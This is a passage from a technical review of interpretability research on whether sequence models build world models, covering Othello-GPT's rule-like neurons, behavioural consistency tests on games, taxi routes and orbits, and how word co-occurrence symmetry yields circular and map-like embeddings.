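The rule fails when A4 captures in another direction and B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move. In 13 of the 50 games examined, at least one of the two squares did not become "theirs". In six of these games, one of the squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, at least one belonged to the player about to move, and the neuron wrongly pushed the network's representation of it towards "theirs". The probe still gave the correct owner by layer 4, so other parts of the network had corrected the mistake.

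The case study also traced how the network checks that B4 is occupied. Neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 when A4 comes before B4 in the transcript. When B4 comes first, three attention heads carry that information forward and switch neuron 377 off. The study did not trace the corresponding check for C4.

Even in the original example, the rule explained only 20% to 25% of the change in C4, because neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the change and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of that neuron's activity. Two other neurons, which also push squares in this line towards "theirs", supplied much of the rest. The network therefore combined several overlapping rules to label one square. The case study offered only a conjecture that the network computes the whole board this way.

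### Neurons for legal moves

Lin and colleagues also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. On 60,000 positions, they found 610 neurons that detected patterns for a particular move with an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. At that standard, neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all the patterns.

Removing these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, so the network must have other ways to predict most moves. In the last layer, removing them raised the probability by 15%. The researchers think those neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves to keep them equal, which is the best prediction for random games.

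Lin and colleagues saw other signs of heuristics. The probe's reading of a square often changed back and forth between layers, as expected if the model adds up individually unreliable rules. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because, for example, a corner cannot be a legal move at the start of the game. But they said they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the many local rules.

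### Testing the rules with decision trees

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), including Karvonen and Rager, automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped.

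In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. When the researchers replaced such neurons throughout whole layers with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The simple rules therefore preserve most of the information that the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

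Singh and colleagues also ran a more specific test. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with control positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | All squares, target | All squares, control | Outer 48 squares, target | Outer 48 squares, control |
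|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall, percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value, % of cases | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, % of cases | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.76 |

The damage was greater where the trees predicted it, by five to ten times according to the abstract. That figure fits the stricter measures on the outer squares, but the average fall in probability was only about twice as large. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the target cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons implement their rules, and that the network has other mechanisms that the trees miss.

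In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) found simple rules mostly in the early layers of a network trained on a 6×6 board. Zhang broke the computation of each feed-forward network into 8,192 possible features, then fitted decision trees to them. The share of features that a tree could identify with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5. This doesn't directly contradict Singh and colleagues, who studied raw neurons in a different network and used a looser standard. Zhang attributes many of the failures to the list of concepts supplied to the trees. The list had no adequate description for 13% to 20% of the features.

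### Copying earlier colours

A rule about the latest move can update the discs near it, but the network also needs the colours of all the other discs. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong based on a bachelor's thesis, describes a circuit that copies colours from earlier positions in the game. The network can then combine these colours with information about which discs have just flipped.

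The copying has to account for the relative labels. A disc that isn't flipped still changes from "mine" to "theirs" when the turn passes, and back again a move later. Labels copied from one move ago therefore need to be swapped, but those from two moves ago do not. Nanda and colleagues had already found attention heads that attend only to alternate moves, which are well suited to this.

The post describes flips with rules that specify a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. It gives mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out such rules. If the work is spread over many neurons, examining them one at a time will reveal only part of it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees miss the circuits described in this post, which carry changes of ownership across moves.

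### What sparse autoencoders find

Neurons may also be the wrong units to examine, since one neuron can take part in several computations. A sparse autoencoder, which had done little for edits in the chess network, rebuilds the activations from a large set of learned features, using only a few at a time. Othello is a good test for this method because researchers already know from linear probes which features they might hope to find.

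Huben and colleagues (2024) trained their own Othello-GPT and a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features. They looked for single features that identified the state of a square with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes passed this threshold for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. The autoencoder found only nine, all for empty squares. After changes to its design and the layer it used, the count rose to 33.

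Their Othello-GPT had trained on only 640,000 games and made illegal predictions 5% of the time. But another team reported very similar results on the original network. At least one of the autoencoder's features was more complicated, and was active when five squares in a line were all white. An autoencoder trained to keep few features active may learn one feature for a common pattern instead of five for separate discs. The missing features therefore don't show that the network fails to represent the board, especially as probes could read the board from the same activations.

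*Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, a 2024 post, instead tested whether an autoencoder's features could together reconstruct the whole board. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders, concluding that they give more robust insight than linear probes into how features combine. The autoencoder's design also matters. *From States to Dynamics* compared eight kinds on a different task, detecting illegal moves from how much the activations change between moves. Using the activations directly gave an AUROC of about 0.68, and the best autoencoder raised this to about 0.75.

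### One network, several rule sets

If a network learns rules this specific, training it on two games might give it two separate boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this in *MetaOthello* by training networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip |
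| DelFlank | Trapped discs disappear, players may move next to any of their own discs, and the starting position differs |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but a scrambled vocabulary names the squares |

The networks used largely the same board representation for both games. In the mixture with NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. With DelFlank the similarity was about 0.67, yet editing one game's board with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using its own. These edits are better evidence of a shared board than the similarity scores because they show that the network's predictions depend on the same directions in both games.

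For Iago, the similarity was about 0.03 before alignment and 0.98 after the researchers rotated one set of directions to match the other. Rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even random directions to 0.68, so a stricter test used a single rotation, fitted on training games and shared by all layers. When the researchers applied it to the activations for new games in ordinary notation, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly at every layer but the last. The two vocabularies had therefore led to the same internal structure in different orientations.

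Sharing a board representation creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both games but produce different positions. In the NoMidFlip mixture, the more often a square's state differed between the two games, the more the network's representations of it differed. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5. They took the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, before any earlier move had revealed which game was being played, and measured the share that went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit one way raised this share from 48% to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%.

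Long games that are legal under both ordinary Othello and DelFlank almost never occurred in the DelFlank training data. On such games, probes recovered about 99% of the ordinary board but only 67% of the DelFlank board, so the network mostly represented the ordinary board. Chawla and colleagues tested only one architecture, trained on pairs of games in equal proportions. Their results are evidence against a separate set of rules and a separate board for each game, but many local rules could still produce a shared board.

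### Does a bag of heuristics count as a world model?

Mitchell thinks the heuristics weaken the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she accepts that the network's internal board affects its predictions, a 2023 result that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove. But she expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. She compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. A person who knows Othello could play on a 10×10 board, but rules tied to particular squares would be of little use there.

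Commenters on the 2024 report replied that a transformer may have no better option than local rules. Nanda had already pointed out that it can't update a finished board after every move. Each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous moves, so it has to work with incomplete boards. Applying rules that are probably right and then correcting the errors is a reasonable way to compute the board in eight layers.

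They also pointed out that local operations can implement an algorithm. A short program that checks every square for legal moves performs many small checks when it runs, and a parallel version would do them all at once. The 1,036 patterns for legal moves are instances of one rule, so neurons that detect most of them could be carrying out such a program. This argument is less convincing for neuron 421, because its rule sometimes gives the wrong owner, and Lin and colleagues found that the rule did not carry over to equivalent lines elsewhere on the board.

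The heuristics are consistent with the evidence that the network uses its board. Many of the rules in layers 5 and 6 depend on the states of squares, and the trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the probe's readings instead of the true board. Editing the network's board also still changes its predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. Under Li and colleagues' 2025 definition, a representation can count as a world model regardless of how the network computes it. If a network meets the definition only approximately, they hold that its world model partly explains its behaviour and that heuristics explain some of the rest.

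Mitchell's stricter standard requires more than a board that probes can read and the network uses. Rules fitted to particular squares and common positions could work almost perfectly on random games but fail when the moves are unusual.

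## 2024 to 2026: Behavioural tests that a readable board does not guarantee

The usual test of a network's behaviour checks only that its most probable next move is legal, which is a weak test of whether its rules hold up in unusual games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a simplified Connect-4 to show this. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts only legal moves until a column fills up. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the program passes the test in more than 99% of positions, even though it represents nothing about the board.

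### Same board, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues compare longer continuations instead. A board determines which sequences of moves can legally follow it, so two move lists that lead to the same board must allow the same continuations. If the lists lead to different boards, at least one continuation must be legal after one list but not the other. This second condition follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, provided that boards that allow the same continuations count as one state.

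In Othello, the move sequences C4-C3-D3 and D3-C3-C4 lead to the same board, on which White can play only C5 or E3. A network that predicts both moves after the first sequence but only C5 after the second fails the same-state test.

The openings C4 and D3 lead to different boards, but White's legal replies to both are C3, C5 and E3, so checking a single next move cannot distinguish them. Checking the two-move continuation C3, D3 can, because it is legal after C4 but not after D3, where the second move would land on an occupied square. A network that treats this continuation as legal after both openings does not distinguish the two boards.

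To score a network, the researchers count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 0.01. Let *L*(*b*) be the legal continuations from board *b*, and *M*(*s*) the continuations the network accepts after move list *s*. Lists *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to boards *b*₁ and *b*₂. *T* is the set of shortest continuations that are in *L*(*b*₁) but not in *L*(*b*₂), and *P* is the matching set for the network, in *M*(*s*₁) but not in *M*(*s*₂). For different boards, the scores are

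recall = |*T* ∩ (*M*(*s*₁) \ *M*(*s*₂))| / |*T*|

precision = |*P* ∩ (*L*(*b*₁) \ *L*(*b*₂))| / |*P*|

Recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. When both lists lead to the same board, there are no real differences, so the network scores 1 if *P* is empty and 0 otherwise. The Connect-4 program scores 1 on this test because it accepts everything after every list. Both tests are necessary because its recall is 0 when the lists lead to different boards.

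The full sets are too large to compute, so the researchers sample 30 continuations from the network for each pair of lists. A single mismatch fails the same-state test. This is strict, since a move with a probability of 1.1% after one list and 0.9% after the other counts as a mismatch.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues tested both networks that Li and colleagues released. They also had each network play games in which a random legal move had a fixed chance of replacing each move the network chose. The last two columns give the share of games in which the network made no illegal move.

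| Othello-GPT trained on | Same-state precision | Different-state precision | Different-state recall | Legal games, 1% replaced | Legal games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The network trained on random games behaves almost exactly as if it worked from a correct board. 97% of its games stayed legal even when half its moves were replaced by the legal moves it had ranked lowest.

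The championship network almost never accepted the same continuations after two different move sequences led to the same board. All its games were legal when it chose every move itself, but when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, 34% of its games contained an illegal move. At that rate, only about 45% of 60-move games contain any replaced move (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), so a single replacement was usually enough to cause an illegal move.

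Some of the championship network's low scores have little to do with how well it tracks the board. It learned to predict expert moves, so it should give very low probabilities to legal moves that experts avoid, and the test counts those moves as rejected. The test boards also came from simulated random games, which differ from expert play. The replacement experiment's results are harder to explain this way, because the network only needs its top choice to be legal.

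The comparison also does not show why the two networks differ. The championship network trained on about 112,000 games and the other on 20 million, so the amount of data could matter as much as its randomness. The championship network's board was also less readable. Even the best probes got about six squares wrong per board, compared with one for the other network, so it is not a clear example of a network that behaves incoherently despite having a readable board.

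### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In a cleaner example from outside games, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides, and on random walks through the same streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The underlying world is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

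| Training routes | Linear probe finds intersection | Same-state precision | Different-state recall | Valid routes, 10% replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Nearly 100% of each network's predicted turns were legal, and without detours at least 96% of the routes were valid. A linear probe could find the current location almost every time in the network trained on random walks, but in half the cases that network accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place. It scored 100% on this same-state test when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its mistakes appeared only in longer continuations.

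The 0.50 depends on the probability cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the network did fairly well on both tests, with a same-state score of 0.79 and a recall of 0.97 on different states. At 0.000001, the same-state score rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11.

They also drew a street map from 6,400 of this network's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just isolated slips.

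Longer training fixes part of the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data, because performance was still improving after the single pass used in 2024. The trained model's same-state score was 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid when 75% of the turns were replaced.

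They then changed the training objective so that a small second network had to predict the transformer's next activations from its current ones and the next turn. This rewards the transformer for keeping a compact summary of its state. The same-state score rose to 0.71 and the other score to 95%. Training the transformer to predict several turns ahead also gave 95% but left the same-state score at 0.64. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this kind of training improved the score on the same benchmark.

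Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 on the same-state test.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Random training data were a less straightforward remedy in chess than the Othello and taxi results might suggest. For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on six sets of games. The networks trained on the most data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had a program play White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

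The program could get every network to make an illegal move. Starting from openings in the training data, it succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, but in just under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games. Even when White played at random, the first network made an illegal move in 67% of games and the second in 11%.

The second network's advantage depended partly on familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started its games with 60 random moves, the program's success rate rose to 86%. They suggest that a network trained on human games tends to return play to positions from its training data. The network trained on random games cannot do this, and chess has so many possible positions that 10 million games may be too few. A network trained on 500,000 random games had a 95% failure rate against random play.

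They also looked for a link between these failures and the board that a linear probe reads from the last layer. A program that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was worse than random play at forcing illegal moves from the networks trained on random games. In at least 80% of the cases where it did force an illegal move from a network with plenty of training data, the move was also illegal on the probe's board, so the network made the mistake even though its activations contained the correct information.

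Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of their networks. They did not test the middle layers, where they might have found a stronger link, and this weakens their conclusion. In Othello-GPT, editing the board in the middle layers changes the moves, but editing it in the last layers does not, even though the board is still readable there. Davis and colleagues had also changed a chess network's moves by editing its internal representation of the board.

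### Learning new tasks from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how networks generalise when they learn something new. If a network organises games by their boards, what it learns about one move list should carry over to other lists that lead to the same board.

The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move lists. They then recorded its predictions for other lists and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same label to lists that share a board, and the other measures how well it separates lists with different boards. Both run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. The scores depend only on whether two boards are the same, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents discs as black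 and white or as "mine" and "theirs".

They trained their own networks for this, including a 12-layer transformer whose top move in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time. This transformer scored 0.70 for shared boards and 0.62 for different ones. An identical transformer with no Othello training before the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. On this test, training to predict moves had not made the network generalise by board.

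The researchers suspected that the networks instead group boards by their legal next moves, and so treat the boards after the opening moves C4 and D3 as the same because both allow the same replies. The transformer's score for separating different boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not, and the other four architectures showed the same pattern. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

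This grouping is real but explains only a small part of why the score was far below 1. The transformer scored 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over those with different legal moves, so almost all the pairs must have had different legal moves.

The random labels may be part of the reason, because two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels. A network that stores the board square by square, as Othello-GPT does, would tend to give such similar boards the same label, which would lower its score.

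Learning Othello first helped a lot on less arbitrary tasks. The same transformer predicted whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without Othello training. For predicting whether black had more discs in the top half of the board than in the bottom half, the accuracies were 96.5% and 85.5%. These answers depend on who owns each disc, so the network had learned reusable information about the board.

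### Kepler or Newton?

The same researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r*. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different law for each sample of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which ignores distance altogether. When the researchers gave a simple model the true positions, velocities and masses, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

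Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data in *From Kepler to Newton*. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 for a linear probe on the token vectors. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

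Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each received. When a transformer received only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The transformer that received 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It also made more accurate predictions than the one that received two.

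A test for Newton's law would not detect this structure, just as probes for black and white discs did not detect Othello-GPT's board. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they have not shown that either network would use what it represents on a new task.

### How often Othello-GPT breaks the rules

*From States to Dynamics* tested the released network trained on random games by having it play 1,000 games, drawing each move at random according to the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. The network made an illegal move at some point in 11.5% of the games, or about 0.2% of the time per move. This is higher than the 0.01% error rate for its top move because random draws sometimes select illegal moves to which the network gives small probabilities.

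The paper also reports a probability of illegal moves that reaches 7.1% at move 58. Its main text describes this as the chance that the next move is illegal, but the formula in its appendix is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ)

where *pₜ* is the probability the network gives to illegal moves at move *t*. This is the chance of at least one illegal move so far, so the risk at any single move is much lower than 7%.

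The researchers then replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones to test whether the activations reflected the change. They used three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and playing a move that would be legal only for the opponent. A linear probe on the activations at the replaced move separated illegal moves from legal ones with an AUROC of 0.94 (chance is 0.5). A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds with 77.6% accuracy (chance is 25%).

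Their other detector needs no labelled violations, because the activations tend to change less than usual around an illegal move. It scored 0.68, or 0.75 with the best sparse autoencoder.

Those figures are well above chance but too low for a practical detector. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the version without an autoencoder caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. In 1,000 moves of the network's own play, about two would be illegal, and the detector would raise more than 300 false alarms. The researchers did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses any of these signals when it predicts a move.

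## February 2026: Why word co-occurrence alone can yield a map

In 2023 Marcus argued that Llama-2's internal states might correlate with location only because texts mention neighbouring cities together. That would give neighbouring cities similar vectors, but it doesn't explain why a weighted sum of activations should produce a latitude or a year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues offered an explanation by deriving circles, timelines and maps mathematically from counts of word pairs. They then found similar shapes in a language model.

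### From pair counts to word vectors

The theory starts with static word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from which words occur near each other. Let *P*ᵢ be the probability of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*. If the two words occurred independently, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix *M* measures the departure from this:

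*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. No entry can exceed 2.

The formula comes from word2vec's training objective. Training increases the inner product *z* of two word vectors when the words occur together and reduces it for words drawn at random. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximated the loss for small *z*. Leaving out adjustable weights, each pair contributes

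*P*ᵢⱼ(*z*²/4 − *z*) + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ(*z*²/4 + *z*)

This is lowest when *z* = *M*ᵢⱼ, so training pushes the inner products of the word vectors towards the entries of *M*.

They can't all match, because a vocabulary of 25,000 words has hundreds of millions of pairs and each vector has only a few hundred numbers. The best compromise uses the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its pattern when multiplied by *M* and is only scaled by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. If *v*ₖ(*i*) is the entry for word *i* in the *k*-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

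*M*ᵢⱼ = λ₁*v*₁(*i*)*v*₁(*j*) + λ₂*v*₂(*i*)*v*₂(*j*) + …

The closest approximation with *d* numbers per word keeps the *d* terms with the largest positive eigenvalues. The *k*-th coordinate of word *i* is then √λₖ *v*ₖ(*i*).

This result is exact only for the approximate loss and a particular weighting of the pairs, but vectors trained this way on Wikipedia closely resembled those from word2vec. In 2026 the researchers skipped training and computed the vectors from the eigenvectors of *M*.

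### Counts that depend only on distance

The key assumption is translation symmetry. This means that, within a set of words such as months or places, how often two words co-occur relative to chance depends only on the distance between them in time or space. January and February should therefore have about the same entry in *M* as November and December.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. For both months and years, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially as the gap in time grew. The main exception for months was how often a month occurs near itself. These values are the diagonal entries of the co-occurrence matrix, and changing them all by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

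Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the months on a smaller, 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. They first separated the month "May" from the verb, which left 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences. They then replaced each entry in *M* with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variance in the original entries.

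The evidence for places is less direct. Karkada and colleagues built an artificial matrix for the 48 contiguous US states in which co-occurrence depends only on distance, and compared its eigenvectors with those of real embeddings. The main patterns matched, but the real embeddings also contained other information about the states.

### Twelve months make a circle

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the gap *d* between them, and call it *c*_d. Number the months *m* = 0 to 11 and consider a wave cos(θ*m*), where θ = 2π*k*/12, so that the wave completes *k* cycles a year. Multiplying it by the matrix adds up contributions from all the months. The two months at a distance *d* from month *m*, one before and one after, contribute

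*c*_d cos(θ(*m* + *d*)) + *c*_d cos(θ(*m* − *d*)) = 2*c*_d cos(θ*d*) cos(θ*m*)

Each gap therefore contributes a multiple of the original wave, and so does the total. This makes the wave an eigenvector. The same argument works for sin(θ*m*), with the same eigenvalue:

λₖ = *c*₀ + 2(*c*₁ cos θ + *c*₂ cos 2θ + … + *c*₅ cos 5θ) + *c*₆ cos 6θ

If *c*₀ is 1 and the entries halve with each additional month of separation, the eigenvalue is 1.98 for one cycle a year and 0.98 for two. The faster waves have eigenvalues between 0.33 and 0.61. The slowest pair of waves therefore has the largest effect on the embedding, and places month *m* at

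√(λ₁/6) × (cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12))

These points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. A constant eigenvector also shifts all the months by the same amount, which doesn't change the shape.

The real months come close to this. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair of waves equal. Storan and colleagues found values of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The median step between months on the first circle was 31 degrees. Across the first four dimensions, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months' names.

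### Years, places and the linear probe

Years don't wrap around, so the matrix has no entries connecting the last year to the first. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for co-occurrence that falls exponentially with the distance between years, exp(−|Δ*x*|/σ), with the years scaled to run from −1 to 1. The eigenvectors are still waves (some shifted by a constant), but their wavelengths depend on the ends of the range. The sine waves sin(*kx*), for example, must satisfy tan *k* = −σ*k*.

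The slowest wave rises through most of the range and bends back slightly near the ends. The next is a single hump. Plotting one against the other gives an open, horseshoe-shaped curve, and faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. The eigenvalues are 2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²), so slower waves again have more influence.

A linear probe can recover the year because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The simplest example uses waves that repeat at the ends of the range:

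*x* = (2/π)(sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …)

The share of the variance in *x* that the right-hand side explains rises with the number of sine waves:

| Sine waves included | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

A range with open ends can be easier, because the waves don't have to return to their starting value. If co-occurrence falls very slowly across the range, the first wave is close to sin(π*x*/2), which alone explains 98.6% of the variance in *x*.

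A probe needs more embedding dimensions to recover a map as accurately as a timeline. Karkada and colleagues proved that in the repeating case the unexplained share of the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/*r* on a line but only to 1/√*r* on a plane, where *r* is the number of embedding dimensions the probe uses. To explain 90% of the variance, a probe needs six frequencies. That takes 12 dimensions on a line, since each frequency has a sine and a cosine, and about 110 on a plane, which has waves in many directions.

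They tested the prediction on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the others. As they added dimensions, the training error fell about as predicted. The test error spiked when the number of dimensions reached the number of training years, but penalising large weights removed the spike.

The theory also fits Gurnee and Tegmark's observation that adding principal components to a probe improved the order of its predictions faster than their exact values. Slow waves can put places or dates in roughly the right order, but accurate coordinates need the faster waves too. A sum of waves that approximates a straight line over one period need not continue the line beyond it, so a probe that works well between its training examples may fail outside their range.

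### The same shapes in other models

Karkada and colleagues looked for these shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve. As predicted, the main patterns for US states varied slowly across the map, both in Gemma and in a smaller Google model that produces one vector per text.

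Some of the structure came from spelling. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. The researchers also left out the strongest pattern for the states because it mostly separated one-token names from two-token names.

Gemma also used context, which a static embedding cannot do. When the prompt was just the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place on the circle at every layer. With the longer prompt, it moved towards its proper position over successive layers. The resulting shape was still the one that pair counts predict.

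In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the circle in a different kind of network. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia and trained an autoencoder to compress each list to 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. The learned vectors for the months formed a circle. The months also formed a circle along their main principal components in the raw data.

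But cyclic statistics don't produce a circle in every network. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features with the same kind of correlations. A nonlinear autoencoder arranged the features in a circle only when it had fewer than six dimensions, which forced it to compress the data heavily. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. In their main experiments, a training penalty on large weights also pushed networks toward using correlations between words.

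### Removing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often the months occur together, it should disappear when that information is removed. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix. They set all the entries between months to 0, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts. Deleting the sentences would also have changed how often the months occur with other words.

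They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words, leaving "May" out of the analysis because of its other meaning. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the values the researchers had erased.

The rest of the vocabulary still contained the information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with "August". The edit changed at most 144 of 625 million entries, and 1,000 dimensions are too few to reproduce every entry separately, so the embedding keeps patterns shared by many words, including seasonal ones.

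The researchers recovered the circle using only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The number words "one" to "seventeen" did not work. However, they had chosen the seasonal words by how the words' vectors related to the months in calendar order. The experiment with the full vocabulary is better evidence because it didn't depend on choosing helpful words.

### The season as a hidden variable

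To explain this, the researchers wrote down a model in which the time of year, *t*, affects how often each word occurs. Word *i* is most common at time *t*ᵢ, and its probability is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)(1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *g* is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)(1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ))

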